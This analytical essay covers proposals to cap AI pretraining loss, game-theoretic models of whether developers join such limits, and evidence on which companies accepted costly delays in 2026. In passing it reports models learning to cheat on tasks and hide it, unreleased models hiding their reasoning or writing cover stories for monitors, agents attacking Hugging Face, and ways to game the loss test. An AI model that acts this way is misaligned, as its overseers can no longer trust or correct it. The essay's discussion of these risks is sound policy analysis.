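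Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among the 19 open-weight models, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carried over to OpenAI and Anthropic, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once the limit left later training as one of the few ways to improve. I expect companies would then put more effort into later training, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

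### How to stay above a limit without being less capable

Kaplan next objects that companies could manipulate the score through how they set up training or format the test. In a silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a company builds an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite and it never reaches any limit.

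Loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a more accurate model can have a worse score. Suppose a model predicts ten tokens, giving the right one a 99 percent chance nine times and a 0.1 percent chance once. Its average loss is 0.70. A more cautious model that gives the right token an 80 percent chance eight times and a 20 percent chance twice has an average loss of 0.50, although its first choice is wrong twice as often. The 2026 paper *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows more generally that perplexity will not always select the more accurate model.

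A company could exploit this by making a model overconfident before the test. This would raise the model's loss without changing its first choices, and the company could reverse the change afterwards. An evaluator with access to the model could detect this fairly easily by correcting the confidence and measuring again, but an evaluator who received only a number from the company could not.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues likewise consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. These comparisons favour loss only if someone outside the company measures it.

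Kaplan's last objection is about incentives, so better measurement wouldn't answer it. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for results can learn to get the reward in ways its developer didn't intend, such as cheating on a task and hiding it. A limit meant to ensure that people can monitor models could therefore make monitoring harder.

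Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes. Pachocki himself thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. If they arrived while a limit was in force, developers might hold them in reserve and jump well past the old limit as soon as it rose. Stein-Perlman adds that anyone who stole the new methods would have no reason to respect the limit. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models, as Anthropic is now doing for 14 days.

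### More measures, and what they would reveal

Kaplan proposes using several measures together instead. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Evaluators embedded in the companies would provide an outside check. Kaplan mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so he wants to measure the research process as well as the models it produces.

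Anthropic had begun to do this in September. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported on the new metrics five days after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three of them, with a snapshot of the company's own figures:

- how much of AI research and development AI does itself;
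- how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents on the company's systems, and intervene in them;
- how the company divides its computing power.

These measures are closer to Kaplan's concern than loss is. If AI were doing almost all of a company's research and people could no longer follow it, that would be alarming at any level of loss. Anthropic also planned to let embedded evaluators monitor these measures. But it published the figures to inform the public, and did not say at what point anyone should stop.

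They are also harder to turn into a limit. Suppose AI writes nearly all the code at two companies, but at one of them people still choose every experiment. The companies would have to agree on whether AI was doing most of the research at both. Much of the evidence is also commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rivals would learn only one fact about a company's models from a loss curve, and very little about how the company made them. This may be the best practical argument for starting with loss, even though it is the cruder measure.

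If developers use several measures, they must also choose whether to stop when any one measure reaches its limit or only when all of them do. Under the first rule, companies will object to the strictest measure. Under the second, a company can keep going by keeping one measure below its limit. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has said which rule he would want.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic still differ

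The two companies agree more about measurement than the exchange might suggest. Both have published a loss curve and want developers to pool such information. Pachocki's proposal allowed for "other measurements" from the start, and he named advances outside pretraining as a weakness before Kaplan did. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways to slow development, but they think a limit on loss would be good and could be part of the best scheme.

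Pachocki wants the main measure to be a benchmark for general intelligence that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", while Kaplan wants it to capture that degree of automation. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to do the checking, but The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay provides for none.

Choosing the level of the limit may be the hardest part. A shared limit stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up while it waits, so the leader has a reason to ask for a distant limit and its rivals for a near one. Nobody can yet tell from the two curves whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have to stop first. That uncertainty might make a limit easier to agree on, but it would disappear as soon as they adopted a common test.

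The companies would also have to agree on when to start again. A "successor" to chain-of-thought monitors could be almost anything, and a company that had waited for months would be tempted to accept a weak one. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that going further is safe. If nobody can, the companies would have to either stop for a very long time or restart at a milestone that provides little evidence of safety.

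Other frontier developers have yet to join in. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that more companies would follow OpenAI, and Don't Worry About the Vase specifically asked Google to do so. Reports on the exchange from 6 and 7 December mention curves only from OpenAI and Anthropic, with nothing comparable from Google, Meta or xAI. For some open-weight models, anyone can download the version from before later training and measure its loss without waiting for the developer, as Ivanov did.

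## Why would expecting severe harm soon make a developer more willing to join?

Even if developers agree on a measure, each has to decide whether a limit is worth joining. Suppose the limit reduces the danger only if rivals keep to it too. A developer would then join if

q·B − c − (1 − q)·e ≥ 0

where:

- q is the chance that its rivals comply;
- B is the expected harm that the limit avoids if they do;
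- c is what the limit costs the developer, for example in delayed releases;
- e is the ground it loses to its rivals if they don't comply.

Staying out counts as zero, because the developer pays nothing and prevents nothing.

In this example, c = 10 and e = 30, in any common unit. Severe harm would mean a loss of 1,000, and a joint limit would make that harm a quarter less likely. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent expects the limit to reduce it to 15 percent, so B is 5 percent of 1,000, or 50. It breaks even when q is 0.5, since 25 − 10 − 15 = 0, and joins if it thinks its rivals are at least that likely to comply. For a developer that puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, B is 2.5. Even if it were certain that every rival would comply, it would lose 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2.5, so it never joins.

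The more likely a developer thinks severe harm is, the less it has to trust its rivals before accepting a costly limit makes sense. A developer that puts the chance of severe harm soon at 4 percent joins only if it is certain of its rivals. At 10 percent, its confidence in them (q) has to be about 0.73, and at 50 percent, 0.26 is enough.

The figure of 1,000 includes only the harm the developer counts as its own loss. A company worth 200 that cared only about its own survival would have a B of 10 at the same 20 percent, and would join only if it were sure that all the others would too. Two companies with identical forecasts can therefore decide differently because the people running one care more about the public.

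### Why the date matters

Companies give less weight to a distant loss than to an immediate one. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a B of 50 shrinks to about 41 if the harm is two years away, 19 if it is ten years away and 7 if it is twenty years away. If the limit starts costing money today, the developer needs a q of 0.56 to join when the harm is two years away and 0.81 when it is ten years away. When the harm is twenty years away, the developer never joins.

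If the harm is far off, the developer can also wait to join. Suppose the harm is ten years away, rivals are certain to comply, and a limit that starts in five years would still achieve 90 percent of the reduction. Joining today is worth 19.3 − 10 = 9.3. Joining in five years is worth about 11.1 in today's terms, because delaying the cost outweighs the small loss of safety. The developer would also know more by then. If the harm is two years away, a limit that starts in five years would be too late to prevent it.

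A developer can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still sensibly refuse a limit this year. Expecting harm predicts willingness to join only when the developer thinks the harm is both severe and close.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The formula leaves out one temptation. If rivals keep to a limit anyway, a developer that stays out can take their customers. Suppose that this is worth 30 and that there are only two developers. The first one's payoffs then depend on how likely it thinks harm is:

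| Chance of harm | Both join | It joins alone | It stays out, rival joins | Both stay out | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7.5 | −40 | 30 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 10% | 15 | −40 | 30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 40 | −40 | 30 | 0 | Assurance game |

At 1 percent, the developer would rather have no agreement. At 10 percent it would like one, but it does better by staying out whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, neither joins and both miss out on the 15 they could have had. A promise alone can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it.

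At 20 percent, the developer still wants to stay out if its rival does, but prefers to join if its rival joins. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The players will cooperate without being forced if each is confident that the other will. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at 16 percent.

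At 20 percent, the temptation also raises the trust a developer needs from 0.5 to 0.8. A conditional commitment removes part of the temptation, since rivals won't hold back for a developer that openly stays out, but a developer could still be tempted to join and secretly cheat.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the players think catastrophe is unlikely. In its model, a side that builds superintelligence either wins or destroys everyone. If the other side pauses, building is worthwhile only when the chance of winning times the prize exceeds the chance of doom times the loss. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected gain and loss are equal at a 10 percent chance of doom. Above that, each side prefers to pause if the other does, which makes the race a stag hunt. If doom is 99 times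 as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

The answer depends heavily on that ratio, which nobody can measure. One commenter on the essay points out that the prize could be as large as the loss, for example to a leader who hopes superintelligence will stop people from ageing. The changeover would then be at 50 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar changeover for two countries, and the same algebra applies to two companies. Suppose that accelerating raises a player's chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent, and that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, so accelerating gains the player 20 on average. If the players expect the shared risk from acceleration to reduce each one's payoff by less than 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect a larger loss, mutual caution is stable,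 which makes an agreement possible, but mutual racing is also stable, so they may not reach one.

### Can a near date make cooperation harder?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that expecting severe harm sooner would make a developer more willing to join. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating. If AI advances very quickly, they may get only one chance to cooperate, and a developer that expects no future dealings has less reason to protect its reputation.

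Abraham and colleagues also list a distant date among the conditions that make cooperation easier. In their repeated game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the players earn ordinary profits. If each player sticks to one strategy, mutual caution is stable when

(chance of arrival ÷ chance of no arrival) × (gain from accelerating − shared risk) < extra profit per round from caution

But the effect of a near date depends on whether the risk is larger than the gain. If the gain is still 20, the shared risk is 30, and caution costs a player 15 in profit each round, then a 10 percent chance of arrival per round makes the left side about −1. That is not below −15, so the players race. A 70 percent chance makes it about −23, so the danger is close enough to outweigh current profits and caution is stable.

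If the shared risk is only 10, a near arrival date has the opposite effect. Suppose caution earns each player 5 more per round, perhaps because customers prefer careful companies. At a 10 percent chance of arrival, the left side is about 1 and caution is stable. At 70 percent, it is about 23 and both players race for the prize. Expecting powerful AI soon therefore makes a developer more cooperative only if the developer also thinks the risk from racing exceeds the gain from getting there first.

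### What fear doesn't change

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate:

- confidence that others will do so;
- a large benefit if everyone cooperates;
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a small gain for one that exploits the others;
- a bad outcome for all if nobody cooperates.

Expecting severe harm mainly makes a developer see more benefit in cooperating and a worse outcome if nobody does. It doesn't by itself make rivals more trustworthy or reduce what the developer loses by stopping alone.

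Expecting severe harm soon can even reduce trust if only one developer is worried. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 20 percent and knows that its only serious rival puts it at 1 percent. The rival has no reason to join, so q is close to zero and the worried developer stays out too. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when companies disagree about risk, the careful ones expect the others to exploit them. The effect on trust therefore depends on how many of the leading developers are worried and whether they know this about one another.

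*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what can happen when everyone understands the danger but nobody can make an agreement. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from no precautions to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

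A team values its own success at 1 and disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from zero, when it doesn't care who wins, to one, when a rival's success is as bad as disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − (importance of capability) ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or zero if this is negative. With the importance of capability set at 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. If two teams have half as much enmity, the risk disappears. All of these teams know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. They do it anyway because they can't bear to lose, so a developer's attitude to its rivals may matter as much as its forecast.

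Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows both teams' capabilities, because close rivals then know they are close. The published loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic could have this effect if they showed that the two companies were level. But the teams in the model choose once and can't respond to each other. If they could, information about who is slowing down might help.

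### What happens when companies can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading company's capability gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The companies in the model care only about profit, so any concern they had for the public would make restraint easier.

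In the model, neither company will hold back permanently if the risk from racing is low. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. The simple participation model has the same pattern, where a developer refuses if it expects little harm and otherwise wants to know what its rivals will do.

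In one example, a company gains twice as much profit from an increase in its own capability as it loses from an equal increase in its rival's. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above a rate of 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of top speed, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Developers give up less by slowing down when safety research is almost keeping up, so they can accept a slower pace at a much lower level of risk. Pacing is also easier to sustain if the companies are patient, because the danger of a race grows over time.

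Expecting severe harm soon may make a developer more willing to join, but only until its models have gone well past what it knows how to control. In the pacing equilibrium, a leading company past that point keeps racing even when the risk is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much profit and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Hidden models are another obstacle, because a company that can train in secret for months may build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle region, pacing therefore works only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

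Two months earlier, the same economists had looked more closely at trust in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where each company can stop for good but doesn't know whether its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may stop at once or race until disaster. If it is high, two companies that are both willing to stop almost always do. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait until it sees the other stop. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused, which is how a worried player in an assurance game would answer.

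Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of harm isn't the only influence on whether people choose unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' choices also reflected what their opponents did, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

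### Would a frightened developer race instead?

A developer that expects powerful AI soon probably also expects enormous rewards from it soon. It may also think its own AI would be safer than a rival's, so fear of severe harm could lead it to develop AI faster.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making a catastrophe more severe does not change the incentive to deploy first if it would harm both sides equally. Suppose AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, whoever deploys first gains 100 and the runner-up gains nothing. The leader can then expect to lose 460 and the follower 500, so both would rather lead, by a margin of 40. If each side would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe instead, the expected losses are 4,960 and 5,000, and the margin is still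 40.

This happens because Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, so the follower's restraint prevents nothing, just as B drops out of the participation formula when q is zero. Tan describes a race between developers who already distrust each other, and doesn't show that they would refuse a limit if they could rely on each other to keep it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well, so their behaviour isn't fixed.

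A company's confidence that its own AI is safer makes the problem worse. If it thinks its AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, the advantage it sees in leading grows by a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do. That is 100 if the harm is 1,000, and 1,000 if it is 10,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The more such a company fears disaster, the harder it races. Several companies can each believe that they are the safest, even though at most one of them can be.

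The participation model can include this belief. Suppose a developer puts the chance of harm at 15 percent if it leads and 25 percent if a rival does, and that being cheated would lower its own chance of leading by 40 percentage points. Being cheated would add four percentage points to the risk of harm. That increase is worth 40, so e rises from 30 to 70, and the developer now needs a q of 0.67 instead of 0.5. If a larger prize raised e to 150, the developer would need a q of 0.8.

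The developer still joins if it is sure enough that its rivals won't cheat, because e matters only when they do. Its fear makes its decision depend more on trust. It may race harder than any other developer if it expects cheating, but accept more than any other if it doesn't. Sharing the prize would also help. In Tan's example, the advantage of leading disappears if the follower receives 40 percent of the prize.

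A larger prize is a more serious obstacle if it also raises c. Even when every rival complies, a limit postpones the profits and benefits of powerful AI. If the developer loses more from the delay than B, it won't join even if it trusts its rivals to comply. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such a company may therefore be unable to stop racing on its own.

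### Would an unworried developer sign anyway?

As Karnofsky noted, if-then commitments seem to require little sacrifice from anyone who never expects a dangerous model. Suppose such a developer puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 5 percent and the overall chance of severe harm at 1 percent. The developer would still lose 10 if the limit applied, but the 5 percent chance reduces its expected loss to 0.5 and lowers e from 30 to 1.5. With a B of 2.5, the developer joins once q reaches 0.5.

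That is the same trust that a developer at 20 percent needed when it had to bear the full burden. The two could sign the same text for opposite reasons. If signing also brought the unworried developer 2 units of good publicity, or helped it prevent a law, it would sign without trusting its rivals at all.

Other industries have also struggled to tell which members of a safety scheme are committed to it. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a safety programme run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, probably in part because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. Membership therefore places demands even on an operator that doubts the danger.

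Developers that don't expect severe harm soon can still differ on whether to join. One that expects progress to stall can sign a capability threshold and give up almost nothing, because it doesn't expect to reach it. One that expects very powerful but harmless AI within two years would reach the same threshold and, in its view, lose money for no benefit, so it should refuse or ask for a higher threshold. One that expects severe harm in twenty years might sign a promise about distant models but resist a limit on its next one.

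A limit can show which of these beliefs a developer holds only if it requires a sacrifice now. If the limit would delay a model that each company plans to release next spring, a developer that expects progress to stall can no longer treat the loss as hypothetical. It would lose the full 10 for a B of 2.5, so it drops out. A developer that expects severe harm soon should accept if it trusts its rivals enough, and should also be willing to pay evaluators to check whether those rivals comply. If it refuses even when it can verify their compliance, it probably expects less harm than it says, or cares less about harm to others.

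## Do the developers that expect harm soon accept more, or do other motives explain who joins?

If the participation model is right, the developers whose leaders expect severe harm soon should be the most willing to accept limits that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to fit this prediction. Their chief executives have warned of catastrophe, and both companies delayed models in 2026 to their own disadvantage. But the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI have also warned of catastrophe, and neither company has announced a comparable delay.

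### What the leaders expect

Leaders talk much more about when AI will become powerful than about when it will do serious harm, and expecting powerful AI soon doesn't imply expecting harm soon. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has praised recursive self-improvement because it could greatly speed up creation. Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. They could agree on when it will arrive and still disagree about whether to stop it.

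The table lists the leaders' statements beside what their companies have given up. Most of the statements come from the evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The last column gives each company's overall score on that index, out of 4.3.

| Developer | When AI becomes powerful | How likely or severe the harm is | Costly steps in 2026 | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
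| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | As capable as people within two years (January 2026) | About a 25% chance of catastrophe (January 2026); agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months (September 2026) | Delayed pretraining, held back releases | 2.66 |
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | More of the world's intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside by the end of 2028 (February 2026) | Superintelligence is "potentially catastrophic" (company statement, November 2025) | Paused training, delayed a release | 2.28 |
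| Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) | AGI in a "handful of years" (2025) | Unclear how controllable superintelligence will be (2025) | None reported | 2.01 |
| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | – | Deception by AI is a "longer-term" risk; biological weapons are a sensible worry (2024) | None reported | 1.32 |
| xAI (Elon Musk) | AI and robots will replace all jobs, no date (2025) | 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (2024); it "could kill us all" (2026) | None reported | 0.65 |
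| Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | – | Agreed with Amodei's call to slow down (September 2026) | None reported | Not rated |
| Nvidia (Jensen Huang) | – | Spoke against a slowdown (September 2026) | None reported | Not rated |

The entries for Microsoft and Nvidia are positions on slowing down, not forecasts of harm, so those two companies add little to the comparison.

Amodei is the most specific. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thinks the two-year forecast may be Amodei's most explicit yet, and notes that he has been better at predicting what AI will be able to do than what will follow from it. Early in 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was only 20 to 40 percent a year later.

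In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expected powerful AI if current trends continued for another year or two. He thought biological dangers might soon follow, and that serious danger from AI acting on its own might come shortly after. He gave no date for his 25 percent figure and no probability for his September warning about the internet. Even these statements therefore don't give his probability of severe harm in the next few years, which is the number required for the model.

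Altman has become calmer as the models have become stronger. In 2015 he said AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI paused its training in 2026.

Google owns Google DeepMind, so the beliefs of Google's leaders matter as well as those of the laboratory's leaders. Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, has called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous", while Pichai told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and that Google's leaders do not.

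### An outside rating of what the companies do

For the July 2026 index, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six.

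Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All nine companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

The ratings favour companies that publish a lot, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pause in August and everything Anthropic has done since September. A bigger problem for testing the role of belief is that companies score higher on some indicators for talking about danger. Under information sharing, a company gains if its leaders discuss catastrophe openly and if they endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so some of the match between belief and score comes from the scoring method itself.

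Converting the letter grades to numbers and leaving out information sharing gives scores of about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. The order stays the same, with xAI still last despite Musk's fears.

### What seven companies can and can't show

Seven companies are too few for a statistical test. Suppose four of their leaders take catastrophe seriously (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk) and two of the companies made real sacrifices (Anthropic and OpenAI). The chance that two companies picked at random from the seven would both have worried leaders is 4/7 × 3/6, or 29 percent, so the pattern could easily be luck. The companies also watch and copy one another, so they aren't independent cases, and deciding which leaders count as worried is a matter of judgment.

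Following Anthropic over time is a little more informative. Amodei published his sharpest warning in January 2026, and in February the company dropped its promise to hold back a model whatever its rivals did. The Future of Life Institute observed that the company's commitments had begun to weaken as its leaders' conviction grew. This counts somewhat against the idea that expecting harm is enough by itself to make a developer accept more.

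It is less awkward if trust matters too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they might support a slowdown. According to the institute, every offer depended on many companies in several countries stopping at once on terms they could verify, and no company offered to go first. A developer that is worried about harm but doubts its rivals would probably behave this way.

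OpenAI made the first sacrifice, in August, while Anthropic still saw no need to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive is the calmer of the two about the risks, but the company probably acted first because its own agents had just attacked Hugging Face. An incident like that may do more to change a company's plans than a probability of harm its leader has quoted for years.

### Musk, Meta and Nvidia

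Musk is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI leads to restraint. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that his company, xAI, has a meaningful safety team or a procedure that connects its thresholds to release decisions. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's ranking and, for the first time, didn't return its survey.

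One explanation is that Musk doesn't mean what he says about the danger. He gave his 2026 warning to jurors in his lawsuit against Altman, where it may have helped his case against a competitor. But he could be sincere and still race. In the participation model, even a worried leader stays out without enough trust in the others, and Musk has sued one of his rivals. He may also think his own AI would be safer than anyone else's, which would make his fear a reason to hurry.

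Meta's decision to sign the White House Accord is less surprising if beliefs at the company have changed. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of fears about harm from AI, left in November 2025. Alexandr Wang, who now leads its work on superintelligence, co-wrote a paper before he joined warning that such systems could help rogue groups engineer biological weapons. Meta's newer safety framework also covers more catastrophic risks, and the company rose from sixth to fourth in the rankings. But the Accord's terms don't delay anything, so Zuckerberg could have signed it without changing his mind.

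Huang's signature is even weaker evidence of what he believes, because he had strong reasons to take part alongside Nvidia's customers and nothing to fear from the terms.

Signatures can also mislead in the other direction. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics", but Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. It has the lowest score in the index. The chief executive of Z.ai (the Chinese developer that signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI) endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but his company has published no safety framework.

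### Pressure from staff

Companies may be slowing down because their employees want it. Four days before Amodei's first essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that public agreement from important people still at Anthropic was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

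The staff had been organising since at least July, when employees of several companies published the open letter from which Amodei took his phrase.

The pressure continued in the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

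OpenAI answered by pointing to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back for safety "even when it costs us". Six days later, both companies published their proposals for the industry. The article can't have been the main cause of the proposals, because OpenAI had set out a new safety process and suggested a common measure before the article appeared.

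Staff pressure could also explain some of the differences between companies. xAI seems to have few safety staff who could apply it. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which would make it harder for worried employees there to speak up.

But employees also have money at stake. Anthropic's could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), and a long pause might reduce the value of their remaining shares. Two dozen unnamed sources are also a small part of two large workforces, and alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

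Even if staff pressure is strong, it isn't really an alternative to belief as an explanation, since these employees want to slow down because they expect severe harm. If they are influencing their companies' decisions, their forecasts matter as well as the chief executive's.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks that competition for employees can also spread good practices between companies. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they accept an offer, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Something similar can happen with customers and the press. He calls this the "race to the top", and stresses that it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

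He names no company that changed its mind this way and no practice that spread, so this is a plausible account from someone with an interest in it. He also sees a tension, because the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but by staying ahead it makes the whole field move faster.

Within hours, OpenAI matched the promise to admit embedded evaluators. But by the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone, according to the Future of Life Institute. Recruits may be able to shame a company into admitting evaluators, which is a fairly small concession, but they have had less success with promises that could make it lose its lead.

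Safety practices can also attract customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large corporate customers, because the same work makes its models more reliable. He doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, but he calls the January essay a marketing message as well as a warning. A safeguard that attracts customers is poor evidence that a company fears catastrophe, and a decision to hold back a release is better evidence because the company can't sell what it holds back.

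### Public opinion and the fear of harsher law

By September the public had turned against unregulated AI, and the congressional elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Offering to slow down may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

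Political spending against AI regulation had become less effective than the industry hoped. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes such regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In October 2026 it reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that favour safety rules were gaining ground (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Future of Life Institute lists mandatory safety testing before release among the rules the fund set out to fight. OpenAI says it gives no money to such funds itself. Despite his donation, Brockman signed the White House Accord and co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits, so either he changed his mind about regulation or he saw that fighting it had become a losing strategy.

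The companies' earlier lobbying is useful here, because it shows what they wanted before the backlash reached its height. This is how the institute records their positions on a California bill about catastrophic risk (SB 1047, which the governor vetoed), on federal law overriding state AI laws, and on an Illinois safety bill (SB 315):

| Developer | California bill, 2024 | Federal override, 2025 | Illinois bill, 2026 |
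|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support, after changes | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Wanted federal leadership | Its trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Supported | Its trade group opposed |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public position | No public position |

Amodei and Musk, the two leaders who backed the California bill in 2024, are also the two in the first table with a stated probability of disaster. This is some of the best evidence that expecting harm leads developers to accept more, because supporting the bill brought them little public credit at the time. The evidence is still limited, because Anthropic first helped to change the bill, Musk only had to write a post, and a law would have bound their rivals too.

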